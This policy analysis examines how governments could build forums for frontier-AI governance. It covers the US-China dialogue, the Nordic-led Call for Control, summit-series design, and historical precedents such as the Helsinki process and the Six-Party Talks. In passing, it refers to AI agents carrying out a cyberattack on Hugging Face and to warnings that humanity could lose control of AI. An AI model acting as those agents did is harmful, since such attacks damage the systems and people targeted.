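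China may not accept a lower tier. It would rank below Canada and Singapore and have no vote, in a body concerned with a technology in which only the United States is ahead of it. China might tolerate this in work on testing methods, where a participant learns something even without a vote. But common standards need balance within the forum, and a country that cannot vote on a standard has little reason to adopt it.

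A less insulting scheme would attach the conditions to subjects instead of countries. Every member would vote on the agenda and on general texts, but groups doing sensitive work would admit only governments that met published security requirements. These requirements would still keep China out of some groups. China might also set its own conditions, and American officials would have to decide whether to accept them.

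### The Call for Control and the charge of duopoly

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi's visit to Washington began, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York for a wider arrangement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

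The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative and repeated the request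 for an institution.

The United States, China and India did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that Britain and France were also missing from the launch list, as were Japan and South Korea. The appeal is not binding and does not name the thresholds, which governments would have to negotiate. By the shares above, its first signatories have at most a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so the success of their institution would depend mainly on governments that have not endorsed it.

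They have kept going, however. Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, though the American and Chinese leaders were still absent in late October. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October, and experts from interested states will now study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries could begin by piloting incident reporting, which they could do without either great power.

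AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought the appeal was too timid. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and thought that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible conduct. Enforcement could begin sooner than a new institution, but governments can pursue both, and enforcement alone would do little about a developer with no business in Europe or the United States.

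An Indian commentator objected in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) that the United States and China had built "a private room for themselves" with their separate dialogue. The writer accepts that a bilateral channel may reduce the risk of miscalculation, but fears that talks on strategic stability could become an attempt to set rules for everyone else. The writer therefore argues that India should help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing do it alone.

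India, the commentator's own country, had not joined the alternative. It has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability. Weaker powers had the same fear in nuclear talks. The commentator thinks India preferred to keep its options open. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, and has stayed out of China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States and China also compete for markets, which may limit how far they can collude and give India something to bargain with.

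The complaint is strongest about how incidents are defined. If the United States and China counted only incidents that threatened one of them, neither would owe a warning to Australia about an AI agent in its health data portal, or to India about one in a Delhi hospital. To prevent this, other governments need a chance to comment on the definition before it becomes settled practice and a way to receive warnings, but they do not need a vote on everything the two countries discuss.

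The usual reply is that talks with more participants move slowly. In The Indian Express, the defence adviser makes this point about consensus talks, which can last a decade while AI changes every few months, but also believes that norms are achievable only when the principal adversaries take part. The adviser draws both conclusions from the UN's long effort to agree on how states should behave in cyberspace.

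### The UN cyber talks as a test case

The UN first convened a Group of Governmental Experts on cybersecurity in 2004. A small number of governments each sent an expert, and the group worked by consensus. According to The Indian Express, the experts spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace.

In 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary cyber norms, which the UN General Assembly endorsed. The norms say that states should not attack critical infrastructure or another country's emergency response teams, and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. States should also cooperate when another state asks for help, and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

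The next group, which had 25 members, broke down in 2017 because they could not agree on how the right of self-defence and international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, apply to cyber operations. In 2018 the Assembly created two forums, a Russian-sponsored working group open to every UN member and a new American-backed group of experts. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, though they could easily have produced rival sets of rules. A single permanent mechanism has since replaced the open group, but its results are still not binding.

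This history supports the complaint about large forums less than one might expect. The slow first decade and the deadlock both happened in the small forum, while the forum open to all 193 members reached consensus in 2021. The larger forum had the easier task, since reaffirming norms takes less bargaining than writing them, and nobody can know whether it would have agreed on the original list. But the 2017 dispute was over when states may use force, and it divided the major powers, who would probably have disagreed just as much in a meeting of five.

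The adviser's other conclusion is too strong. In 2001 a group of mostly Western governments signed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a binding treaty that neither Russia nor China has joined. So governments can agree on rules without their main adversaries, but the rules will not bind those adversaries.

Russia's consent to the norms in 2015 also did not guarantee that it would follow them. That December, a few months after the experts had agreed that states should leave critical infrastructure alone, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The norms had wide legitimacy, and critics could cite them as a standard, but they gave Ukraine little assurance that Russia would follow them.

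AI negotiators could still follow the sequence that worked in 2015, when a small group wrote the norms and the General Assembly endorsed them. It probably helped that the group included experts from Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia as well as from the great powers, so other governments could not dismiss the norms as an arrangement between the United States and Russia.

### Can middle powers earn weight by building models together?

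Middle powers may want more than a chance to comment on a text. In a blueprint published through Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries, which they call "bridge powers", develop frontier models jointly. Bridge powers have substantial skills and resources, but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone.

They argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese models may lose access to them, get a worse version or have to accept bad terms. If it avoids foreign models, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. A partnership could escape this choice because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so several countries can share the cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028,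 and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion, though they warn that these numbers are unreliable.

Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers already have much of what they need. The EU planned five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. In November 2026 the plan was for seven, with about €30 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Abecassis and colleagues, however, expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. They argue that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier while spending much less than the leaders, and that a partnership could concentrate on reliable models, which hospitals, banks and governments need.

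Their evidence on talent is weaker. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States or China. This figure counts a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California as potential Canadian talent. Some of these people might return for a good salary and a project they believed in, but it does not show how many.

The partnership would also need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so it would have to ask for permission to buy them from the United States, the country it hoped to bargain with. The November chip rule has made this problem more pressing for countries such as Singapore.

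Abecassis and colleagues believe that members would gain influence even if they never took the lead. That seems partly right, because a model slightly behind the frontier would give members an alternative if a foreign supplier cut them off, and the engineers who built it could assess other governments' claims about their own models. But such a model would give Washington and Beijing little reason to make concessions, since neither would need it. A project that reached the frontier would have more influence, and would also add another developer to a race that the dialogue was meant to make safer. The blueprint answers that a responsible project could encourage better practice elsewhere by competing for researchers. This is possible, although companies can also compete by paying researchers more.

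France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a smaller version, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in the first quarter of 2026. CFG's *frontier ai initiative* described it as the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world. All the partners are European, so it is still far from a coalition of middle powers.

Middle powers already have other kinds of leverage they could use now, which would probably win them a seat sooner than a joint model would. The Netherlands has ASML, and the EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell to its citizens. Britain has one of the strongest government testing bodies, whose expertise its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to other countries in November. He also wants AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

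### Where companies fit

Companies own the frontier models, employ most of the people who understand them and are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. A dialogue can't do much without these companies. But any agreement would also restrain them, so governments have to decide what role to give them.

A company can appear as a witness, informing governments without taking part in their decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI did this at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and Altman said that humanity could lose control of its future. The Indian Express reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control in the same chamber. The two chief executives could draw attention to the danger but could not change the position of the US government, under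 whose laws they work.

Chief executives also choose what to disclose, so a forum should hear from people who don't work for them. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and CNA reported that he thought the recent incidents mainly reflected engineering failures. A forum that invited both sides would get a better account of the Hugging Face attack than one that heard only from OpenAI.

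Observers take part more regularly. Adan and colleagues would let companies join technical working groups, such as those on standard methods for evaluating models, but not the groups that set the network's priorities. They suggest admitting only companies that keep the voluntary safety promises they made at the White House and in Seoul, so that a company that broke its promises would risk losing its place.

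Companies can also sign commitments themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House accord in September that provides for internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but nobody can enforce them. On 9 November, seven companies signed a text at a remote meeting organised by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised to report known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models, and their evaluations are supposed to cover malicious use and loss of control. Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also took part, although neither of their countries was among the first signatories of the Nordic appeal.

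The French government announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power. Even so, a company's signature can be useful when the promise concerns something it controls directly, such as a mechanism for shutting down a model. It is less useful when keeping the promise would make the company lose ground to a rival that has not signed. In that case, governments have to impose the same duty on both companies through domestic law.

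None of these roles should include a vote on what governments do. Officials discussing the Hugging Face attack would have needed OpenAI's engineers to explain what the agents had done, and then to leave before the officials discussed what to require of OpenAI.

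## Growing a new forum out of an existing negotiation

Governments that already meet about one subject can add AI to their agenda faster than they can found a new body. The American and Chinese officials who discussed AI in September 2026 had been negotiating over tariffs for 19 months, so they did not have to settle who would lead each side. Starting from an existing negotiation can save months of preparation, but disputes from that negotiation may carry over into the new forum.

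### What a new forum inherits

Membership is the easiest thing for a new forum to take over from an existing negotiation, because governments do not have to argue again about who should take part. Contacts are probably worth more, since officials who have bargained for years know which of their counterparts can get an answer from a president and which can only promise to report back. The existing talks may also supply a venue, a mandate from leaders broad enough to cover the new subject, and procedural habits, such as who chairs and whether one objection can stop a decision.

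The drawbacks come from the same sources. Negotiators who have spent a year trading tariff cuts for soybean purchases may treat AI safety as one more thing to trade, so issue linkage can begin unplanned. If the original talks collapse, the new forum can immediately lose its officials and its next meeting.

### The Six-Party Talks and their working group

North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The United States, China and North Korea met in Beijing that April, and in August they added South Korea, Japan and Russia. China hosted and chaired the talks. At least five of the six governments wanted to end North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

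In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. The six countries in the talks also agreed to negotiate a permanent peace on the Korean Peninsula "at an appropriate separate forum" and to look for ways to cooperate on security across Northeast Asia. But four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks for more than a year over the frozen money and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

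The talks recovered in February 2007, when the six created five working groups. Russia chaired the one on a "Northeast Asia peace and security mechanism", which could have become a permanent regional forum. Tytti Erästö and Fei Su of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, write in a 2026 essay that North Korea suspended plutonium production in 2007 and 2008 in return for fuel and sanctions relief. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. The UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea said it would never return to the talks, and the working group ended along with them.

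The group had no standing outside the nuclear talks, so it ended when North Korea left them. It did not end over a dispute about regional security. All six countries still had reason to worry about clashes at sea or a misread missile test, and they might have gone on discussing these risks.

Erästö and Su would therefore leave disarmament out and start again with a dialogue limited to preventing war and the use of nuclear weapons. It could set up military communication channels and rules for sharing information about forces. They would add Mongolia, which is neutral and already hosts unofficial talks. Governments could still negotiate disarmament elsewhere if a chance arose. An earlier SIPRI paper, *Clearing the path for nuclear disarmament* (2025), supports part of this diagnosis. It attributes the failure of past diplomacy largely to coercive demands for immediate disarmament.

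One objection is that such a dialogue would treat North Korea as a legitimate nuclear power. Erästö and Su concede that leaving the issue out would be politically hard for China, Japan and South Korea. But some specialists from the region already separate the long-term goal of denuclearisation from the next meeting. In the podcast *A Sea of Uncertainty* (Da, Greitens and Suzuki, 2026), the South Korean scholar Chung-In Moon proposes that negotiations begin with a freeze and end with denuclearisation. Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the University of Texas calls the choice between the two an unnecessary binary.

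They were speaking after the 36th meeting of the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, an unofficial forum of scholars and officials. It began in 1993, ten years before the Six-Party Talks, and has continued for 17 years since they ended, probably because a government gains little by walking out of a meeting that cannot commit it to anything. For the same reason, it has had little direct effect on policy. One of its founding aims was to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, and the country now has an estimated 60 warheads.

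### The Helsinki process

Since the 1950s, the Soviet Union had wanted a conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders. Western governments agreed only after the hardest questions had been moved to other negotiations. The four powers that occupied Berlin settled access to the western half of the city in a separate agreement, which took effect in June 1972. NATO also insisted on separate talks about reducing troops in central Europe.

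Preparatory talks opened at Dipoli, a conference centre outside Helsinki, on 22 November 1972 and lasted until the following June. Diplomats used them to work out the agenda and the rules. They sorted the subjects into groups, soon known as baskets, for security, economic and scientific cooperation, and humanitarian matters. Decisions would need consensus, and each state would take part in its own right, not as a member of an alliance. Foreign ministers approved the plan in July 1973, and their officials then negotiated in Geneva for almost two years. The leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975.

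The bargain depended on issue linkage. The Soviet Union got a declaration that Europe's frontiers were inviolable, and Western governments got promises on human rights and on contact between people across the divide. Both sides also agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Linkage worked better here than with North Korea, partly because the governments exchanged only written commitments, in one document signed on the same day. North Korea and its partners were trading fuel and reactors in stages, and at each stage either side could accuse the other of having stopped first.

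The Final Act was a political commitment in which the signatories also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977, and governments kept arranging further meetings. The next, in Madrid, began less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Poland declared martial law during it. After adjourning for eight months in 1982, the delegates agreed to hold a conference on military confidence-building. In 1986 that conference gave states a right to inspect one another's exercises. Governments gave the process a permanent secretariat after the Cold War, and in 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

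The separate talks on troop cuts in Vienna lasted from 1973 to 1989 and produced no agreement. If the same diplomats had tried to settle troop numbers at Helsinki, they might never have agreed on the Final Act.

West Germany had accepted the existing borders in treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970, so the Helsinki conference mostly confirmed a situation that nobody was about to change by force. AI diplomats lack that advantage, because neither the United States nor China regards the present distribution of AI capability as settled. Erästö and Su also cite a recent proposal for Northeast Asia that borrows Helsinki's mixture of formal and informal meetings but describes the conference's top-down approach as unrealistic for the region.

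### Two forums of the 1990s

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created its security forum by extending an existing meeting. Its foreign ministers met every year and then held talks with their counterparts from partner countries such as the United States and Japan. In July 1993, in Singapore, they agreed to start a wider security forum that would also include China and Russia. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in Bangkok a year later with 18 participants, and North Korea joined in 2000. Attending the forum required little more of the ministers than an extra day of travel. ASEAN kept the chair, which suited both the United States and China because neither would have accepted the other as chair.

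A 1995 concept paper proposed that the forum move from confidence-building to preventive diplomacy and then to handling conflicts. More than thirty years later, the forum still does mostly confidence-building. SIPRI describes its discussions as often "general and declaratory rather than operational", and its membership is too broad for it to deal with the particular problems of Northeast Asia. The forum has survived many regional crises, but largely because it requires so little of its members.

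The Middle East arms control group was more ambitious. After the Madrid peace conference of October 1991, Israel negotiated separately with its neighbours while five working groups took up regional problems such as water and refugees. The United States and Russia sponsored the group on arms control and regional security, which first met in Washington in May 1992. Israel, the Palestinians and 13 Arab states eventually took part. Syria and Lebanon refused to attend, and the sponsors had not invited Iran or Iraq.

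For two years the delegates made good progress on practical matters. They drafted rules for preventing naval incidents and giving notice of military exercises, and planned a regional communications network. But Egypt wanted Israel's nuclear programme on the agenda from the start, while Israel was willing to discuss it only after peace and a long period of confidence-building. Egypt pressed harder as governments prepared for their 1995 decision on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The group held its last full session in December 1994, and its work stopped in 1995 with most of the drafts unused.

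### Why some survived

| Forum | Were the essential members there? | Where did the hardest dispute go? | Could the forum meet if its originating talks failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Party working group, 2007 | Yes | Into the main talks, on which the group depended | No | Ended in 2009 |
| Helsinki process, 1972 | Yes; only Albania refused | Into separate talks on Berlin and on troops | Yes, since each meeting set up the next | A standing organisation |
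| ASEAN Regional Forum, 1994 | Yes, after North Korea joined | Members mostly avoided it | Untested, because ASEAN never stopped meeting | Still meets, with few practical results |
| Middle East arms control group, 1992 | No | Into the group itself | Doubtful | Stopped in 1995 |

A new forum seems to last when governments settle or discuss their worst dispute elsewhere and its meetings do not depend on progress there. The Six-Party working group did not last even with full attendance, though the absence of Syria, Iran and Iraq would have limited anything the Middle East group achieved. A forum also needs a task that officials can finish, or it may end up like the ASEAN Regional Forum.

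Design may explain less than this comparison suggests. Both superpowers wanted calmer relations in Europe in the 1970s, and governments that want a forum to last usually manage to give it dates and a separate agenda. North Korea might have walked out of a better-designed working group too. Still, Madrid is fairly good evidence that the arrangements mattered, because the delegates kept meeting when superpower relations were at their worst in years.

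### The trade channel as parent

The channel behind the US-China AI dialogue opened with an introductory video call between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng on 21 February 2025. RNBO's *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He trade economic complaints in call* (2025) reports that Bessent complained about fentanyl and economic imbalances, He Lifeng complained about tariffs, and the two agreed to keep talking. That October, China tightened its controls on rare earths and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. KBS World's *Top Economic Policymakers from US, China Hold Talks ahead of Leaders’ Summit* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng then spoke by video and agreed to hold another round as soon as possible. A trade truce followed before the end of the month.

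An AI dialogue gains a good deal from this because Bessent and He can reach their presidents, and each has seen the other keep talking through a crisis. They also usually meet just before the leaders do, so the leaders can approve an agreement when they meet. The foreign-policy officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had none of these advantages by 2026, after two years without a session. Separate talks would have had to start with a dispute over whom to send.

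The two governments have also kept their hardest dispute, over export controls, out of their AI talks, at least formally. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the September talks that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But keeping the two subjects apart is harder for the negotiators than it is on an agenda. Bessent speaks for the same government that issued the November chip rule, and shortly before the September talks he had warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. He Lifeng therefore knows that Bessent wants China to stay behind in AI even as he proposes shared safeguards.

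The Banco Delta Asia case shows how this could go wrong. In 2005 the US Treasury was enforcing financial law while American diplomats were negotiating a nuclear deal, and North Korea treated both as the policy of one government. The chip rule has done less damage so far. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi still called for coordination on AI safety when he met Trump three days after the rule came out. China also has far more to lose from a rupture than North Korea had.

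The dialogue's independence from the trade talks is weaker. Trump and Xi endorsed it themselves in September, but China's commerce ministry placed it under the trade consultation mechanism, and the Xinhua report in China Daily on the September talks mentioned AI only in its last sentence. If the two governments let their trade truce expire on 10 January 2027, Bessent and He will have more urgent things to discuss than testing methods, and one of them may refuse to meet the other.

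Another offshoot of the same channel, the Board of Trade, has developed faster. It dates from the May summit and held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards, according to Ng. In early December, the AI dialogue's November session had still not been publicly confirmed. Officials may have reasons to keep a meeting about security quiet, and farm trade is an easier subject than AI. Even so, the Board shows that the trade negotiators can give a subject its own body and experts when they want to.

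They could do the same for AI without waiting for better relations. Bessent and He could remain patrons of the AI dialogue while named deputies ran the sessions on dates set independently of trade rounds. They could also state in writing that the incident channel stays open if either side suspends the trade talks. APLN's *Breaking the Korean Peninsula Nuclear Stalemate*, which reports a statement advising governments before the May summit, similarly recommends that the United States and China cooperate on Korean security separately from the rest of their relationship.

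Even with such a promise, a leader could cut off the dialogue as a punishment, as China did with its climate and military talks in 2022. But he would have to break a published commitment to do it, and officials who wanted to continue the talks could point to the text. Moving the dialogue out of the trade channel completely would be riskier for now, because the dialogue would lose the two men who can get decisions made, and the agencies with AI expertise have not yet shown that they can replace those men.

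### Other places to start

Governments could also add talks on frontier AI to existing forums, mostly in Asia. The assessments below use the same test and are based on analogy with the four precedents.

| Starting point | Members it would bring | Dispute it would bring | Own dates and staff | Most plausible use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 21 economies, including the US, China, Russia, Japan and Taiwan | American opposition to global rules; Taiwan's status | Yearly summit; small secretariat in Singapore | An occasion for side meetings; work on AI-enabled fraud |
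| China-Japan-South Korea summits | Three, without the US | Wartime history, Taiwan and the American alliances | Secretariat in Seoul; irregular summits | Contact points for incidents in the region |
| ASEAN | 11 members; the US and China attend its partner meetings | Rivalry between the US and China in the region | Fixed yearly meetings; secretariat in Jakarta | A trial of incident reporting |
| P5 process of the nuclear powers | US, China, Russia, Britain, France | The size of nuclear arsenals; the war in Ukraine | A rotating coordinator | Human control of nuclear weapons |
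| US-China-Russia summit | Three | The same two disputes | None announced | A line on AI in talks about nuclear risk |
| Revived Six-Party Talks | US, China, Russia, Japan and both Koreas | North Korea's nuclear weapons | None; the talks ended in 2009 | Very little at first |

APEC has the best attendance of the six but little ability to act. Two days before its leaders met in November 2026, Chen Xu, who chaired the preparatory talks for China, claimed there was an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). But ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the leaders' text only praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI, and notes that the forum cannot take decisions.

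The delegates had struggled even with the vocabulary. UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026) reports that Taiwan's delegation said the disputed terms included "AI" and Trump's "SI". The delegation also warned against reducing the disagreement to one between the United States and China, and said that negotiations over APEC texts often run to the last minute. The governments agreed to address the malicious use of AI, in a passage that also covers data leaks and online fraud. That could support practical work against criminals, but Trump used the same summit to reject global regulation of AI.

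APEC helped mainly by bringing Trump, Xi and Putin to Shenzhen on the same day, much as ASEAN's yearly meetings brought together the ministers who founded its security forum. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which is also meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi also urged regular high-level exchanges and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. An AI incident channel among the three countries would fit his description, though the declaration does not mention AI.

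An AI forum that grew out of the Trump-Xi-Putin summit would inherit the dispute over nuclear arsenals. The last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. China has little incentive to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thinks the summit could at best begin a process that leads to sustained negotiations. An AI item that had to wait for those negotiations to succeed would be in the same position as the Six-Party working group.

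The P5 process is somewhat more promising for the narrow subject of nuclear command. Britain started it in 2009 as meetings among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. China led their work on a joint glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015, and the five could add terms that the Lima commitment left undefined, such as "human control". The United States, Britain and France have each promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and China agreed to this with Biden, so Russia is the only one of the five that has not done so.

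The summits of China, Japan and South Korea also grew out of another group's meeting. The three countries' leaders began with a breakfast on the sidelines of an ASEAN gathering in Manila in 1999, held their first separate summit in 2008 and opened a secretariat in Seoul in 2011. They held no summits between May 2012 and November 2015 or between December 2019 and May 2024, but the secretariat kept working. It could therefore reasonably maintain a list of emergency contacts, but the group would be poorly suited to setting limits on frontier AI because the United States is not a member.

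Revived Six-Party Talks would include the United States and the region's major AI powers. The political climate has also improved slightly. Da Wei of Tsinghua University said on the podcast by Da and colleagues that the division of Northeast Asia into two blocs had eased somewhat over two years, because American relations with China and Russia were becoming more stable. But nobody has yet persuaded North Korea to attend, and adding AI would give it another issue on which to withhold cooperation. Even Erästö and Su's version, which leaves out the nuclear question, should show that it can meet regularly before anyone adds a second difficult subject.

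One argument for involving regional bodies such as ASEAN comes from a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank. Writing in Global Times (2026), the scholar responds to an article from Australia's Lowy Institute that called regional coordination a "third path" in AI governance. The scholar wants regional organisations to complement the US-China dialogue by raising their members' common concerns and building better mechanisms for reporting safety incidents. The UN could then help turn regional experiments into a wider consensus. The scholar also warns that regional rules could become trade barriers, and that one country in a region might write them for the rest.

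This division of labour suits ASEAN's habits. Its members build no frontier models, so they could not negotiate limits on them, but they could test a common form for reporting incidents, as Singapore's prime minister has suggested for interested countries. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, reached a similar view from surveys and interviews with experts. It rated incident reporting, shared lists of risks and help with building expertise as the most feasible kinds of cooperation, because governments can do all three without revealing sensitive technical details.

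Ebner and colleagues also compared Latin America, which has no regional framework for AI, with the African Union, which has one. They expect Latin American governments to converge slowly and recommend starting with informal dialogues and non-binding statements. Their evidence is expert opinion, and governments with a regional framework may have one because they already cooperate well. Still, an ASEAN member could show its neighbours a draft reporting form at their next scheduled meeting, while a country outside any such framework would first have to find partners.

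## Host, secretariat, calendar and decision rule

ASEAN can put a draft before its members at the next meeting because it has fixed dates and a permanent staff. The AI summit series has neither, so much depends on the host, as the four summits so far show. Each host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and which text to propose, and its officials can turn to other work after the summit.

### One summit, four subjects

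| Summit | Host's main subject | Who signed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A scientific report, since updated; the first safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies signed a separate text | Companies' safety frameworks; the network of institutes |
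| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | About 60 countries, including China and India; the US and Britain refused | Some funding for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development, especially in the Global South | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Too early to judge |

As Velasco, Martinet and colleagues recount in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), South Korea hosted the second summit jointly with Britain and kept Britain's guest list and format. Ministers could therefore continue where they had stopped, and companies promised in Seoul to present risk-management plans at the next summit. France, which hosted that summit, prepared for more than 90 countries and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. The summit's declaration merely noted the promises companies had made in Seoul.

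Oweke once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he describes the Paris summit as a shift from safety towards investment and adoption, and says India wanted to put the Global South at the centre. Switzerland will host in 2027, and he sees early signs that the summit will return to safety and security.

Each host had good reasons for its choice of subject. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so a summit only about the dangers of foreign models offers them little. But governments will find it hard to make progress on a subject that summits take up only every few years. The outputs that lasted were mostly those that somebody was responsible for continuing, and nobody had that responsibility for the declarations. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had a team to write the scientific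 report, and the safety institutes had their own budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the companies' promises.

The G20's focus also changes with its host. This year it is deregulation, and in 2027, under Britain, AI is to be central, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use that year to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, which is a good reason to try, but Britain will have only a year, and the next chair can drop the subject.

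A fixed host would prevent this drift, but other governments would have to trust it. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, is the clearest example. The foreign ministry gave it three aims: cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinated governance. The action plan published with the proposal also called for AI risk testing and for governments to share information about threats. The plan therefore includes safety but puts development first.

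*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. The signatories were probably China and the 28 countries with which it formed AI partnerships there. Experts at a closed meeting summarised in the paper noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and called the launch more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. A permanent office in Shanghai could still run training programmes well, but it would be a poor place to settle a dispute between China and the United States.

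### Who does the work between meetings

In a study written at Oxford in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared ways to make the summit series less dependent on each host. They proposed that a core group of 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, discuss advanced AI, with the leading companies as observers. The host would invite many more countries to a separate discussion of AI's benefits, which makes the proposal a version of tiered membership. The table gives their options and recommendations for the other choices. Its last column lists signs of a bad choice, some of them inferred from the summits held since.

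| Choice | Options | Recommendation | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; competing bids; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and core countries in each region bid; the core group decides two years ahead | The host lacks money or expertise, or drops unfinished work |
| Agenda | The host alone; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | The previous, current and next hosts plan together; a committee of core countries sets the agenda on advanced AI | Every summit opens a new subject |
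| Secretariat | The host's staff; a small lasting team beside them; an independent office | The small lasting team | Nobody can say which promises governments have kept |
| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups; about every six months; yearly, with a meeting in between | Yearly, with an interim meeting of ministers and experts | Repeated speeches if too often; improvised meetings if too seldom |

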